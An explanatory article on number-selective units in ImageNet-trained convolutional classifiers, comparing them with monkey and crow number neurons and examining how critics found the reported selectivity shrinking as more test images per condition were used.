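# Numerosity tuning in image classifiers trained on ImageNet

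## Numerosity, tuned neurons and image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns the name of the object in it. A unit is a single element of a network layer, with one response value for each image. Some classifiers that were never trained on number contain units that respond more strongly to, for example, four dots than to two or eight, even when the size and spacing of the dots vary. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported such units in a network that had learned only to name objects. Researchers are still working out where the units come from.

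The finding drew attention because the units resemble neurons that physiologists had already recorded in the brains of monkeys, crows and people. The tests used to identify the units, and most of the terms used to describe them, come from the animal studies.

### Judging number without counting

Numerosity is the number of items in a visible set, which people and animals can perceive without counting or using number words. *The neuronal code for number* (Nieder, 2016) reviews the evidence for this ability. Adults can estimate the number of dots in a display shown too briefly to count. People who never learned to count and infants who do not yet speak can do the same. Insects, fish, amphibians and birds choose between sets by the number of items in them. Perceived numerosity also adapts, as perceived colour does. After looking at 400 dots, people judge a display of 100 dots to match one of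 30.

Psychologists call this capacity the approximate number sense. It becomes more precise with age. *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number* reports that newborns can tell 4 items from 12, a ratio of 1:3, and six-month-olds can tell 8 from 16. Ten-month-olds manage 2:3, six-year-olds 5:6, and adults up to 9:10. Very small sets are easier to judge than these ratios would suggest. In an experiment described by the University of Bonn (2023), people judged whether the number of dots they saw was odd or even. With fewer than five dots, they usually answered correctly and without hesitation, but with larger numbers, errors and response times rose steadily.

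These judgments consistently show two effects. The distance effect is that close numbers are harder to tell apart than distant ones. For example, 5 is harder to tell from 6 than 2 is. The size effect is that, for a fixed difference, large numbers are harder to tell apart than small ones, so 8 and 9 are harder than 2 and 3.

The Weber-Fechner law accounts for both the distance effect and the size effect. Under this law, the strength of a sensation is S = k log(I), where I is the physical magnitude and k is a constant. If the magnitude is a number of dots, the difference in sensation between n₁ and n₂ dots is k log(n₁) − k log(n₂) = k log(n₁/n₂), which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. So 6 is easier to tell from 2 (a ratio of 3) than from 5 (a ratio of 1.2), which is the distance effect. Likewise, 3 is easier to tell from 2 (a ratio of 1.5) than 9 is from 8 (a ratio of 1.125),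 which is the size effect. The law also predicts that telling 8 from 12 should be about as hard as telling 2 from 3, although the difference is four times as big.

### Number neurons

In the standard experiment, an electrode records from single neurons while a monkey looks at a display of dots, remembers it for a second, and responds when a later display has the same number. Some cells fire most for one number, called the cell's preferred numerosity, and progressively less for numbers further from it. In trained monkeys, Nieder puts the share of such cells at 20–30% in the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and at 15–20% in the ventral intraparietal area, further back in the parietal cortex.

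A cell that fires for four dots may be responding to something other than their number. More dots usually cover more area, for example. If an experimenter holds the total area constant, each dot has to shrink as the number rises, and the cell might be responding to dot size. No single display removes every such cue, so physiologists use several stimulus sets, each a type of dot display that holds some visual property constant across numerosities. They count a neuron as number-selective if its response changes significantly with number but not with the stimulus set. They test this with an analysis of variance, which checks whether average responses differ between conditions by more than trial-to-trial scatter would produce. The usual significance threshold is 0.01, at which about 1% of cells would appear to vary with number by chance.

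Training animals to judge number might itself create the number-tuned neurons later recorded in them. To avoid this problem, Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual “sense of number”*, trained two monkeys to match the colour of dots. The displays held one to five dots, but number was irrelevant to the task. The monkeys matched colours correctly on about 98–99% of trials. When the experimenters later made all the dots black, so that only number could guide the choice, both animals performed at chance. Even so, 13% of 238 parietal neurons and 14% of 268 prefrontal neurons responded differently to different numbers. About 10% in each area did so regardless of the stimulus set. The parietal share was close to what earlier studies had found in monkeys trained to judge number, while the prefrontal share was about half of what those studies had found.

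Crows showed a similar result, which is more surprising because birds have no layered cerebral cortex and last shared an ancestor with mammals some 320 million years ago. In *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*, Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of colour task and found that 48 of 403 neurons (12%) were number-selective. Shuffling the data reduced the share to the expected 1%. The share was 20% in crows trained on number, but the untrained birds' cells were just as sharply tuned. Training seems to add number-selective cells in this part of the crow brain without making them more precise.

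The human evidence comes from neurosurgical patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded from 585 neurons in nine patients while they did simple sums, with quantities shown as dots or numerals. Activity varied with the number of dots in 16% of the neurons and with the value of the numeral in 3%. The result shows that people have such neurons but does not establish how they arise, because the patients were educated adults doing arithmetic.

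The phrase "never trained on number" also needs care when applied to the monkeys and crows. No experimenter had rewarded them for judging number, but they had spent their lives looking at groups of things. Wagener and colleagues point out that only recordings from young crows at the moment their eyes open could separate inborn wiring from visual experience. Newly hatched chicks come close to that case, and *Numerosity as a visual property* cites recordings of number-selective cells in them, which favours inborn wiring. The same question arises for artificial networks, where it is much easier to test because a researcher can examine an untrained network, which has random starting weights and no experience.

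Some number-sensitive cells have no peak. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons whose activity changed in a graded way with number from 2 to 32. They suggested that such cells may provide input to the cells that peak at a particular number. The network counterpart is a monotonic unit (also called a "summation unit" in some papers), whose response only rises or only falls as numerosity grows.

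### The tuning curve

A tuning curve is a cell's or unit's average response plotted against numerosity. On an ordinary number axis the curves of number neurons are lopsided, with a steep side towards small numbers and a long slope towards large ones. On a logarithmic axis they become close to symmetric. A bell curve on a logarithmic axis captures this:

r(n) = exp(−(log₂ n − log₂ p)² / (2s²))

Here n is the number of items shown, p is the preferred numerosity, and s sets the width of the curve, measured in doublings. The response r is a fraction of the maximum, so it equals 1 when n = p.

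A cell with p = 4 and s = 1 responds most strongly to four dots, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2. For two dots the logarithm is 1, the difference is −1, and r(2) = exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. For eight dots the logarithm is 3 and the difference is +1, so r(8) is also about 0.61 because the difference is squared. Halving and doubling the number reduce the response equally, so the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale it is asymmetric. The numbers 2 and 6 are both two away from the peak, but r(6) is about 0.84, while r(2) is about 0.61.

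The distance and size effects follow if an animal's judgments depend on cells like this. Going from four dots to five lowers the example cell's response only from 1 to 0.95, which a little noise can hide, while going from four to eight lowers it to 0.61. If the preferred numerosity is 16 instead and s is still 1, one extra dot lowers the response only to about 0.996, so the cell barely distinguishes 16 from 17. This curve is as wide as the first when measured in doublings, but four times as wide in dots. At half the maximum height, the curve for p = 4 runs from about 1.8 to 9 dots, and the curve for p = 16 from about 7 to 36.

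The formula is an idealisation. Single trials are noisy, and smooth curves appear only after averaging over many trials or many cells. Nieder allows that the logarithm may itself be an approximation, though it has given the most symmetric curves of the compressed scales researchers have tried. Preferred numerosities at the ends of the tested range can also be misleading. If an experiment stops at five dots, a cell that would respond most to seven will appear to prefer five. Viswanathan and Nieder thought this was the likely reason so many of their neurons appeared to prefer five.

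### How a convolutional classifier works

The classifiers are convolutional networks, and the one Nasr and colleagues built is fairly plain. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 32 filters, each a grid of weights covering 9 by 9 pixels. At every position in the picture, the network multiplies each of a filter's weights by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A first-layer filter might detect an edge at a certain angle. Each position in each feature map is one unit.

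Next, rectification replaces every negative number with zero, by the rule f(x) = max(x, 0). Without a step like this, a stack of filter layers would amount to one large weighted sum, which a single layer could compute. Pooling then divides each map into blocks of 2 by 2 units and keeps only the largest value in each block. This halves the height and width of the map and makes the exact position of a feature matter less.

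The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its units respond to combinations of the earlier features, and later layers repeat the process. The last filter layer has 768 maps of 7 by 7 positions. Nasr and colleagues chose the sizes so that each unit in this layer receives input from the entire picture. A unit with input from only one corner could not track the number of dots in the whole display.

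To name the object, the network first averages each of the 768 maps into a single value. A final category layer then combines these values into 1,000 scores, one per category, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Other classifiers, including AlexNet, an older network that many number studies use, differ in the number and size of their layers but also apply filters, rectification and pooling before a final category layer.

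### What ImageNet training asks for

These studies use a version of ImageNet with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has one label, which names its most prominent object. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of photographs, and the training program computes an error for each one, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next batch. Nasr and colleagues went through the full set ten times.

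That error does not include any measure of quantity. A photograph of one tennis ball and a photograph of five can both have the label "tennis ball", and the network does best if it gives the same answer to both. If anything, one would expect such training to make a network ignore number. The pixels contain information about how many things a photograph shows, but the labels don't include it.

Earlier models of the number sense dealt with number more directly. In some, such as Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's 1993 model, the modellers set the connections by hand. Another, by Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi, learned without labels from images of object sets. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, describe the number-sensitive units that emerged in it as mostly resembling monotonic ones.

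Some sensitivity to number is easy to explain in a network that learns only to name objects. A feature map for small round shapes has more active positions when the picture contains more of those shapes, so a unit that adds up the active positions will respond more as the number grows. It is harder to explain why a unit would respond most to four items and less to either fewer or more. Networks of this kind serve as models of the ventral visual stream, the pathway that recognises objects. This complicates the comparison with the brain, because Nieder reports that neurons in the inferior temporal lobe, a late stage of that pathway, do not seem to take part in processing numerosity.

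*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) reports number-tuned units both in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and in the same network with random weights, which had never processed a photograph. The second result conflicts with Nasr and colleagues' proposal that number selectivity is a by-product of exposure to natural images.

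## Recordings from a trained classifier shown dot displays

Nasr and colleagues showed their trained classifier displays of dots, recorded the response of every unit in one layer, and applied the statistical test that Nieder's laboratory had used on monkey neurons. The network's weights stayed fixed during the recordings at the values learned from training on photographs.

### The network and the displays

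The network has eight convolutional layers, which apply filters, and five pooling layers. Units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps reduce one another's responses, imitating the inhibition between nearby neurons in visual cortex. Nasr and colleagues trained the network for ten passes through ImageNet, then tested it on 50,000 new photographs. It named the object correctly in 49.9% of them, where random guessing would give 0.1%.

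They then removed the part of the network that turns features into category names and recorded from the last convolutional layer. This layer has 37,632 units, arranged in 768 maps of 7 by 7 positions.

Each display showed 1 item or an even number of items from 2 to 30, which makes 16 numerosities. There were three stimulus sets. In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels, so total dot area rose with number, from about 154 pixels for one dot to about 4,600 for thirty.

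The first control set kept the average distance between pairs of dots at 90 to 100 pixels and their total area at 1,200 pixels, so a single dot had a radius of about 20 pixels and each of thirty dots had a radius of less than 4. The second control set used a mixture of circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. When there were more than four items, their convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all of them, was a pentagon of constant circumference.

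Nasr and colleagues generated seven images for each of the 48 combinations of numerosity and stimulus set, or 336 images in all. They chose this number to match the monkey experiments.

### The selection test

The test is a two-way analysis of variance, carried out separately for each unit. It treats the unit's response to an image as a sum of five parts:

response = overall mean + effect of numerosity + effect of stimulus set + interaction + scatter

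The interaction is how much the effect of numerosity differs between stimulus sets. The scatter is the variation among images with the same numerosity from the same set. For each of numerosity, stimulus set and interaction, the analysis computes F, the ratio of the variation due to that effect to the scatter. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least that large by chance if the effect were absent. A unit counts as number-selective if p is below 0.01 for numerosity and above 0.01 for both stimulus set and interaction. Zhang and Wu (2020) state the second condition explicitly in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*.

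A smaller, invented experiment shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are only three numerosities (2, 4 and 8) and three stimulus sets, with seven images for each combination, and that the scatter has a variance of 4. Two units give these average responses:

| Stimulus set | Unit A, 2 dots | Unit A, 4 dots | Unit A, 8 dots | Unit B, 2 dots | Unit B, 4 dots | Unit B, 8 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
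| Standard | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Constant total area | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied shapes | 4.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Across the three sets, unit A averages 5 for two dots, 9 for four and 6 for eight. These averages differ from the overall mean of 6.67 by −1.67, 2.33 and −0.67, and the squared differences add up to 8.67. Each average comes from 21 images, and three averages have two degrees of freedom, so the variation due to numerosity is 21 × 8.67 / 2 = 91. Dividing by the scatter of 4 gives F = 22.8. In an experiment of this size, F has to exceed about 5.0 for p to fall below 0.01, so numerosity clearly affects the unit's response. The same calculation gives F = 0.1 for stimulus set, far below the threshold, and F = 0.6 for the interaction, where the threshold is about 3.7. Unit A therefore passes the test, and its preferred numerosity is four, which has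 the highest average.

Unit B responds to the total area of the dots. Its response rises with the number of dots in the standard set, where more dots cover more area, but stays at 10 in the constant-area set. Its F for numerosity is 30.3, higher than unit A's, but it fails on both stimulus set (F = 28) and the interaction (F = 7.6). A unit could also fail on the interaction alone, for example if it preferred two dots in one set and eight in another but had the same average response to each set.

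An animal's neuron responds differently each time the same display appears, but the network always gives the same response to the same image. All the scatter in a unit's responses therefore comes from differences among the seven images in a combination, such as where the dots lie. So a low p-value for numerosity means that changing the number of dots affects the unit more than rearranging them does.

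Some units will pass the test by chance. At a threshold of 0.01, about 376 of 37,632 units would appear to vary with numerosity even if none did, and nearly all of those would also pass the other two conditions. Viswanathan and Nieder confirmed the 1% error rate for their monkey data with 506,000 tests on shuffled responses. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* still applies the same thresholds without correcting for the number of units.

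A less obvious weakness is that a unit meets two of the conditions by not showing a significant effect. A unit that depends slightly on dot size can pass because seven images per combination are too few to reveal the dependence. Zhang and Wu object that the experiment's sample was too small.

### Which numbers the units preferred

Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the test, nearly ten times as many as chance would produce. At least one unit preferred each of the 16 numerosities, but the distribution was very uneven:

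| Preferred numerosity | Units | Preferred numerosity | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,110 | 16 | 54 |
| 2 | 826 | 18 | 25 |
| 4 | 494 | 20 | 24 |
| 6 | 374 | 22 | 19 |
| 8 | 126 | 24 | 21 |
| 10 | 163 | 26 | 43 |
| 12 | 58 | 28 | 81 |
| 14 | 50 | 30 | 133 |

More than three-quarters of the selective units preferred six items or fewer. Part of this imbalance arises because the tested numbers are sparse at the low end of a logarithmic scale and crowded at the high end. A unit that would respond most to three dots is counted as preferring two or four, while one that would respond most to 23 is counted as preferring 22 or 24, which are proportionally much closer. If preferences were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, about eight times as many units would prefer two as prefer 22. The actual ratio is 43, so small numbers are over-represented even after allowing for the spacing.

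The rise from 24 to 30 probably occurs because 30 was the largest number tested, so units that would peak above 30, or never peak, also count as preferring 30. Units that prefer 1 are ambiguous in the same way. Together, the two groups contain 1,243 units, about a third of the total. Nasr and colleagues classed few of these as monotonic (0.5% of the layer), based on how well a straight line fits the tuning curve.

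The 49 units in each feature map apply the same filter at different positions, so if one is number-selective, others in its map may well be too. In principle, all 3,601 selective units could fall within 74 of the 768 maps. The paper's percentage is a share of units, so it doesn't directly show how many different filters are involved.

### The shape of the tuning curves

Nasr and colleagues averaged the responses of all units with the same preferred numerosity and rescaled each average to run from 0 to 1, which gave 16 pooled tuning curves. Each curve peaked at its preferred numerosity and fell gradually on either side, except that the curves for 1 and 30, the smallest and largest numerosities tested, had only one side.

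The peak is weak evidence, because Nasr and colleagues used the same responses to find each unit's preferred numerosity and to draw its curve. Units with purely random responses, sorted and averaged this way, would also produce a curve that peaks at the preferred numerosity. But the rest of that curve would be flat, because a random unit that happened to respond most to ten dots would be no more likely to respond strongly to twelve than to thirty. The measured curves instead fall gradually on either side of the peak, which suggests that the units respond to number as an ordered quantity.

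On an ordinary number axis, the pooled tuning curves were steeper towards small numbers than towards large ones, like those of number neurons. Nasr and colleagues measured this asymmetry by fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the data on four scales: the number itself (the linear scale), its square root, its 0.33 power, and its logarithm. The last three scales are compressed, so the step from 20 to 21 is smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Since a Gaussian is symmetric, it should fit best on the scale where the tuning curves are symmetric.

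It fitted significantly better on every compressed scale than on the linear one (p = 0.003 for the square root, 0.001 for the power of 0.33 and 0.009 for the logarithm). The three compressed scales did not differ significantly from one another, so the fits support compression but not specifically a logarithmic scale. This matters because the Weber-Fechner law requires the distance between two numbers to depend only on their ratio, which is true only of the logarithmic scale. On a square-root scale, the distance from 2 to 4 is 0.59 and the distance from 4 to 8 is 0.83, although both steps are doublings.

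The widths of the fitted curves give some further support for the logarithmic scale. On the linear scale, units that preferred larger numbers had much broader curves (correlation between width and preferred numerosity, r = 0.96). On the logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.20 and not significant (p = 0.47), which is consistent with a constant width. But with only 16 curves, a modest trend could easily go undetected.

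### Displays with no dots

Zero is a harder case for a theory of number perception because an empty display has no items to perceive. Monkeys, crows and honeybees nevertheless treat an empty set as a quantity next to one, confusing it with one item more often than with two. Some neurons in monkeys and crows also respond most to empty displays. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) looked for similar units in the classifier.

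Nasr and Nieder used the same network design and selection test, with displays of 0 to 4 dots. They used 600 images, or 40 for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set, compared with seven in the earlier experiment. The empty display was always the same dark image, so the network would have given the same response every time, without the variability that the analysis of variance needs. They therefore added noise by multiplying the output of every convolutional unit by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The noise lowered object classification accuracy only from 49.9% to 48.6%.

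The test picked out 3,939 units (10.47%), and a fifth of them preferred the empty display. On average, the response of these units fell with each added dot from zero to three. The drops from one dot to two and from two to three were both highly significant (p < 0.0001), so the units did more than signal a blank screen.

That gradual decline is important because an empty display has no dot area, so the control sets cannot match it to other displays in total area, and a unit that prefers it might simply prefer darkness. But a unit that responded only to darkness would respond equally to one, two, three and four dots in the set with constant total area, and less with each extra dot in the standard set, where each dot adds light. This difference between the sets would appear as an interaction, and a strong enough interaction would disqualify the unit.

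As in the first experiment, the tuning curves were broader for larger preferred numerosities, and Gaussians fitted them better on a logarithmic scale (r² = 0.90) than on a linear one (r² = 0.84). For the units that preferred zero, a straight line also fitted the decline in their responses better on a logarithmic scale. This last result needs some caution because zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to choose where to place an empty display on the scale, and that choice may affect the fit.

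Nasr and Nieder repeated the recordings over a wider range, from 0 to 30 dots in steps of two, and 3,496 units (9.3%) passed. Of these, 23.1% preferred zero, close to the original fifth, and 27.1% preferred four or more, compared with 29.7% for the narrow range. The preference for empty displays therefore does not depend on testing only very small sets.

### The comparison with monkey neurons

Nasr and colleagues compared the classifier's tuning curves with monkey recordings that Nieder and Merten published in 2007 in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*. The two monkeys had learned to match displays by number, using the same 16 numerosities shown to the classifier. Of 519 neurons recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 150 (29%) were number-selective while the display was visible, and 138 (27%) while the monkey was remembering it.

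The neurons closely resemble the network in several respects. More neurons preferred one dot than any other number, and larger preferences became progressively rarer, apart from a slight rise from 26 to 30 while the display was visible. Nieder and Merten expected some excess at 30 because it was the edge of their range too. The neurons' tuning curves also fitted a Gaussian better on compressed scales than on a linear one, again with no significant difference among the compressed scales. The width of the curves increased by about 0.38 dots for each extra dot in the preferred numerosity on the linear scale, but hardly changed on the logarithmic scale.

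Nieder and Merten also ran a check relevant to the problem of peaks created by sorting. They randomly split each neuron's trials in half and found its preferred numerosity separately in each half. Over 100 splits, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.80 while the display was visible, so the preferences were largely stable from trial to trial. If the same images are used both to choose the preferred numerosity and to draw the curve, the network's pooled curves have no comparable support.

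The network's match to the monkey data is less impressive for the share of number-selective cells than for tuning. In the monkeys that supplied the tuning curves, the share was three times the network's 9.6%. Nasr and colleagues compared the network's share with the roughly 10% found in monkeys that had never learned to judge number. This choice is reasonable because the classifier had no number training either, but the tuning curves and the percentage therefore come from different animals. The untrained monkeys had also seen only one to five dots.

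A share of about 10% has been found in trained animals as well as untrained ones. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (2026) reports roughly that share of selective parietal neurons, during the presentation of the number, in monkeys performing a task that required them to produce numbers themselves. The percentage varies with brain area, training and the number of trials, so a match between a network layer and one of the published figures is weak evidence that the network and the brain work alike.

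Nieder (2025) points out a more basic difference in *Numerosity coding in the brain*, writing that current models, including the networks of 2019 and 2021, fail to capture important properties of number neurons. In the networks, the layers that contain number-selective units have access to the whole display. Many neurons have no such access through their receptive field, the part of the visual scene where a small spot changes the neuron's activity. One prefrontal neuron that Nieder describes responded most to five dots in the centre of the screen, although its receptive field was in a far corner. Other number-selective neurons had no measurable receptive field. Such neurons must get information about the display from other neurons, through connections that the classifier lacks.

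The brain also represents number in sequences of events and across senses such as vision and hearing. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that their network processes only items shown at the same time, and that counting events over time involves different mechanisms. The recordings therefore show that the network and the brain can have very similar tuning curves for dot displays, but not that they share a mechanism for number.

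### The by-product claim

Nasr and colleagues concluded from these results that number selectivity can emerge "as a by-product of exposure to natural visual stimuli", without any training on number. They argued that the number sense may not need a specialised system, since ordinary vision appears to be sufficient. Nieder said in the University of Tübingen's *"Number sense" arises from the recognition of visible objects* (2019) that this could explain why newborns and untrained wild animals can judge number.

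Outside reactions were mixed. In *Scientific American*'s "An AI System Spontaneously Develops Baby-Like Ability to Gauge Big and Small", the neuroscientist James DiCarlo said that networks trained to recognise objects learn "other things for free". Véronique Izard, who studies mathematical thinking, suggested that the number sense emerged as a by-product of learning to recognise objects and that evolution did not select for it directly. The psychologist Peter Gordon doubted that the network was responding to number. Gordon thought that pictures with the same number of dots resemble one another in low-level features such as lines, angles and shading.

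The three stimulus sets answer part of Gordon's objection, because a unit that followed dot size, total area or the outline of the group would usually respond differently across the sets and fail the test. But the sets control only the properties the experimenters thought of, and each leaves others free to vary, such as the dots' combined perimeter. When total area is fixed, perimeter grows with the square root of the number of dots, so thirty dots in the constant-area set have about five and a half times the perimeter of one. In the standard set, they have thirty times the perimeter. The test will exclude a unit that simply follows perimeter, but it may miss one that responds to a mixture of edges, sizes and spacing whose effects roughly cancel across the three sets.

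The word "by-product" also covers three explanations that Nasr and colleagues did not separate. Number selectivity might come from learning to assign object labels, as Izard's comment implies. It might come from exposure to natural images, in which case a network trained on the same photographs without labels should develop it too. Or it might come from the arrangement of filters, rectification and pooling, in which case even a network with random weights should have selective units. The paper's phrase "mechanisms inherent to the visual system" fits this last explanation at least as well as the other two. So does the appeal to newborns, who have had almost no exposure to natural images. If number selectivity requires such exposure, something else must take its place before birth.

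Recordings from a trained network cannot show which of these explanations is right, because under all three the trained network would contain number-selective units. Nieder described almost ten per cent of the artificial neurons as having "specialized in a certain number", which implies that they changed during training, but only a comparison with the network's earlier state could show that. In 2021, Nasr and Nieder recorded from an untrained copy of the network and found selective units there too, but they noted that their study does not address how the units develop during training.

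The recordings also don't show whether the classifier uses the tuning. The complete network averages each feature map before the category layer, so the response of a unit tuned to four dots is just one of 49 averaged into one of the 768 values used to name the object. Nasr and colleagues removed the averaging and category layers before presenting any dots. They trained a small separate network to match displays by number from the selective units' responses. Its success shows that the responses carry information about number, but not that the classifier uses this information to name objects.

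## Repeating the selection test with more images

Zhang and Wu repeated the selection test on the object classifier with between 5 and 100 images for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set. The share of number-selective units shrank as they added images, whereas a real effect should become easier to detect with a larger sample. With 7 images the share was 9.6%, the same as Nasr and colleagues had reported, but it fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80.

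If 3,601 units really responded to number, testing with 80 images should have confirmed them and probably revealed others with weaker tuning. The resemblance to monkey neurons also disappeared. With 30 or 50 images per combination, Zhang and Wu had too few units left to draw a full set of tuning curves. Units can still pass the test with a large sample, as about 60% did at 100 images in a network they trained on number. With only seven images, they also found "selective" units in a network with random weights. They concluded that the original result was an artefact of a small sample.

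The conference's reviewers largely agreed. One called it "imperative to publish" the criticism. The meta-review of Zhang and Wu recommended acceptance mainly because of this result, as a caution against relying too much on the selectivity of individual units.

### How many units would pass by chance

The analysis tests each unit separately, so the number of units matters only because each extra test is another chance for a unit to pass by accident. The gap between 336 images and 37,632 units, which Zhang and Wu blamed, is therefore not a problem in itself.

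Suppose a unit's responses are pure noise, varying from image to image with no relation to numerosity or stimulus set. It has a probability of 0.01 of appearing to vary with numerosity, 0.99 of showing no effect of stimulus set, and 0.99 of showing no interaction. If the three tests are independent, the probability of passing is

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0098

In a layer of 37,632 such units, about 369 would pass, compared with the 3,601 that passed in the original experiment.

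The three tests are not quite independent because they all compare an effect with the same scatter, but this hardly matters in an experiment of this size. Units in the same feature map are also not independent, because they share a filter. This doesn't change the expected count of 369, but it makes the actual count vary more. Even if all 49 units in every map always gave the same result, the standard deviation of the count would be about 134, and 3,601 would be 24 standard deviations above the expected count.

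A fluke in the images is a more serious possibility, because every unit receives the same images. If the dots happened to lie nearer the centre in the displays of ten, for example, thousands of units might appear to respond to ten. Such a fluke should not recur with new images, but the high counts did. Nasr and Nieder found that 10.47% of units passed the test with a new set of displays, and *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* reports 5.7% for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

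The chance calculation also does not depend on the number of images, because the threshold of 0.01 fixes the false-positive rate at 1% whether there are 7 images per combination or 80. If units passed only by chance, about 369 should have passed at every sample size. Chance therefore explains a count of zero no better than a count of 3,601, so something else must have removed the units.

Chance is a better explanation for the units that preferred large numbers. If 369 units were spread evenly over 16 numerosities, there would be about 23 for each. Nasr and colleagues found 25, 24, 19 and 21 units preferring 18, 20, 22 and 24 dots, about as many as noise would produce. The even spread is a rough assumption. Responses to a single dot probably vary more with its position than responses to thirty dots do, so noise units would peak at small numbers more often. But no plausible adjustment for this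 would produce the 826 units that preferred two. Zhang and Wu's plots also suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the preference for small numbers. Even in the object classifier, the units they found for 1, 2 and 4 had clear peaks like those in the network trained on number, and they wrote that this deserved further research.

### Why adding images removes units

Extra images make all three effects in the selection test easier to detect. This makes it easier for a unit to meet the condition for numerosity and harder to meet the other two, which require that the effect not be significant.

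Unit A, the invented unit from the worked example of the selection test, shows what happens. It responded most to four dots in every stimulus set, with slightly different averages in each. If those averages and the scatter stay the same as images are added, each F value grows in proportion to the number of images:

| Images per combination | F for numerosity | F for stimulus set | F for interaction | Interaction threshold | Result |
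|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 | Passes |
| 20 | 65 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | Passes |
| 80 | 260 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Fails |

All three rows describe the same unit. The evidence that it responds to number is eleven times stronger with 80 images than with seven. It fails the selection test with 80 images because that is enough to detect that its preference for four dots is slightly weaker when total area is constant.

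A non-significant effect is therefore not evidence that the effect is absent. To show that a unit is invariant to display type, a researcher has to show that any effect of display type is small. In the 2019 experiment, an interaction whose variance was about 7% of the scatter would have had only a 50% chance of being detected. An effect of numerosity, which has fewer degrees of freedom, would have had the same chance at about 5%. So a unit could often pass the test even if the part of its response to number that differed between display types was as large as the part that was common to them.

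This supports a narrower version of Zhang and Wu's criticism. Nasr and colleagues described the units as tuned to "abstract numerosity", but their sample was too small to establish that much abstraction.

True invariance would also be surprising in a network like this. Compared with the constant-area set, the standard set has about an eighth of the dot area when there is one dot and nearly four times the area when there are thirty. A fully invariant unit would have to give exactly the same average response to these different pictures, and training on object labels provides no reason for it to do so. Almost every unit probably depends on display type to some degree, so a large enough sample will disqualify all of them.

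The fall to zero therefore shows that hardly any unit in the classifier ignores display type entirely, but the units may still carry information about number. Zhang and Wu tested their number-trained network on dots that varied more in size than those in its training images. Its share of selective units also reached zero at 100 images per combination, yet it chose the correct number from 16 options for 64% of the displays, so its units must have carried information about number.

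The same network supports Zhang and Wu in another respect. On displays like those it was trained on, most of its units kept passing the selection test as the number of images grew, so a network can become nearly invariant to these display types if its training rewards that. The object classifier's units are much less invariant.

Zhang and Wu could test these explanations by reporting which condition units fail as images are added. Units selected only because of noise would lose their significant effect of numerosity, while units with small display effects would keep the numerosity effect and gain a significant effect of stimulus set or a significant interaction. The published curve shows only the share of units that met all three conditions.

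### Conflicting counts in later studies

Nasr and Nieder's 10.47% is hard to reconcile with that curve. They used 40 images for each combination, but Zhang and Wu's share had already fallen to about 2% with 20 images.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing the studies by images per combination. The test for an effect of stimulus set compares the average responses to whole sets, so its sensitivity depends on the number of images in each set. Nasr and Nieder had 200 images per set, which is between the 112 in the original experiment and the 320 that Zhang and Wu had when their share reached 2%. In the original design, 200 images per set would be equivalent to 12 or 13 per combination.

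The three stimulus sets used in 2021 were also more alike. Dots in the standard set had a radius of 18 pixels instead of 7, so in one-dot displays the standard dot had about 85% of the area of the constant-area dot. The empty display was the same dark image in all three sets. Because the displays varied less between sets, fewer units would have failed the test by responding to that variation.

Finally, the random noise that Nasr and Nieder added to the network increases the scatter and can hide a small effect of display type, as a smaller sample would. It can also hide an effect of numerosity, but is less likely to if that effect is strong.

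It is unclear how much each difference contributes. Nasr and Nieder's second test used 0 to 30 dots, a range closer to the original, and gave 9.3%, so the narrow range cannot fully explain the conflict unless that test used few images per combination. Their code is public, and running it with and without the noise, at several sample sizes, would probably resolve it.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, suspected that a classifier trained on photographs might represent number but fail to show it on dot displays, which look nothing like photographs. They therefore trained and tested their networks on generated pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and donuts. The networks had the same basic design as the original classifier, with 37,632 units in the final layer.

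They tested these units on 16,000 images, 1,000 for each of the 16 numerosities. They replaced the three dot sets with familiar objects that shrank as the number rose, familiar objects that did not shrink, and unfamiliar objects. In the network trained to name objects, 147 units (0.39%) passed, and more than 70% of these responded most strongly to one item. The network learned ten kinds of object instead of the ImageNet categories, so this is not a direct repeat of the 2019 experiment.

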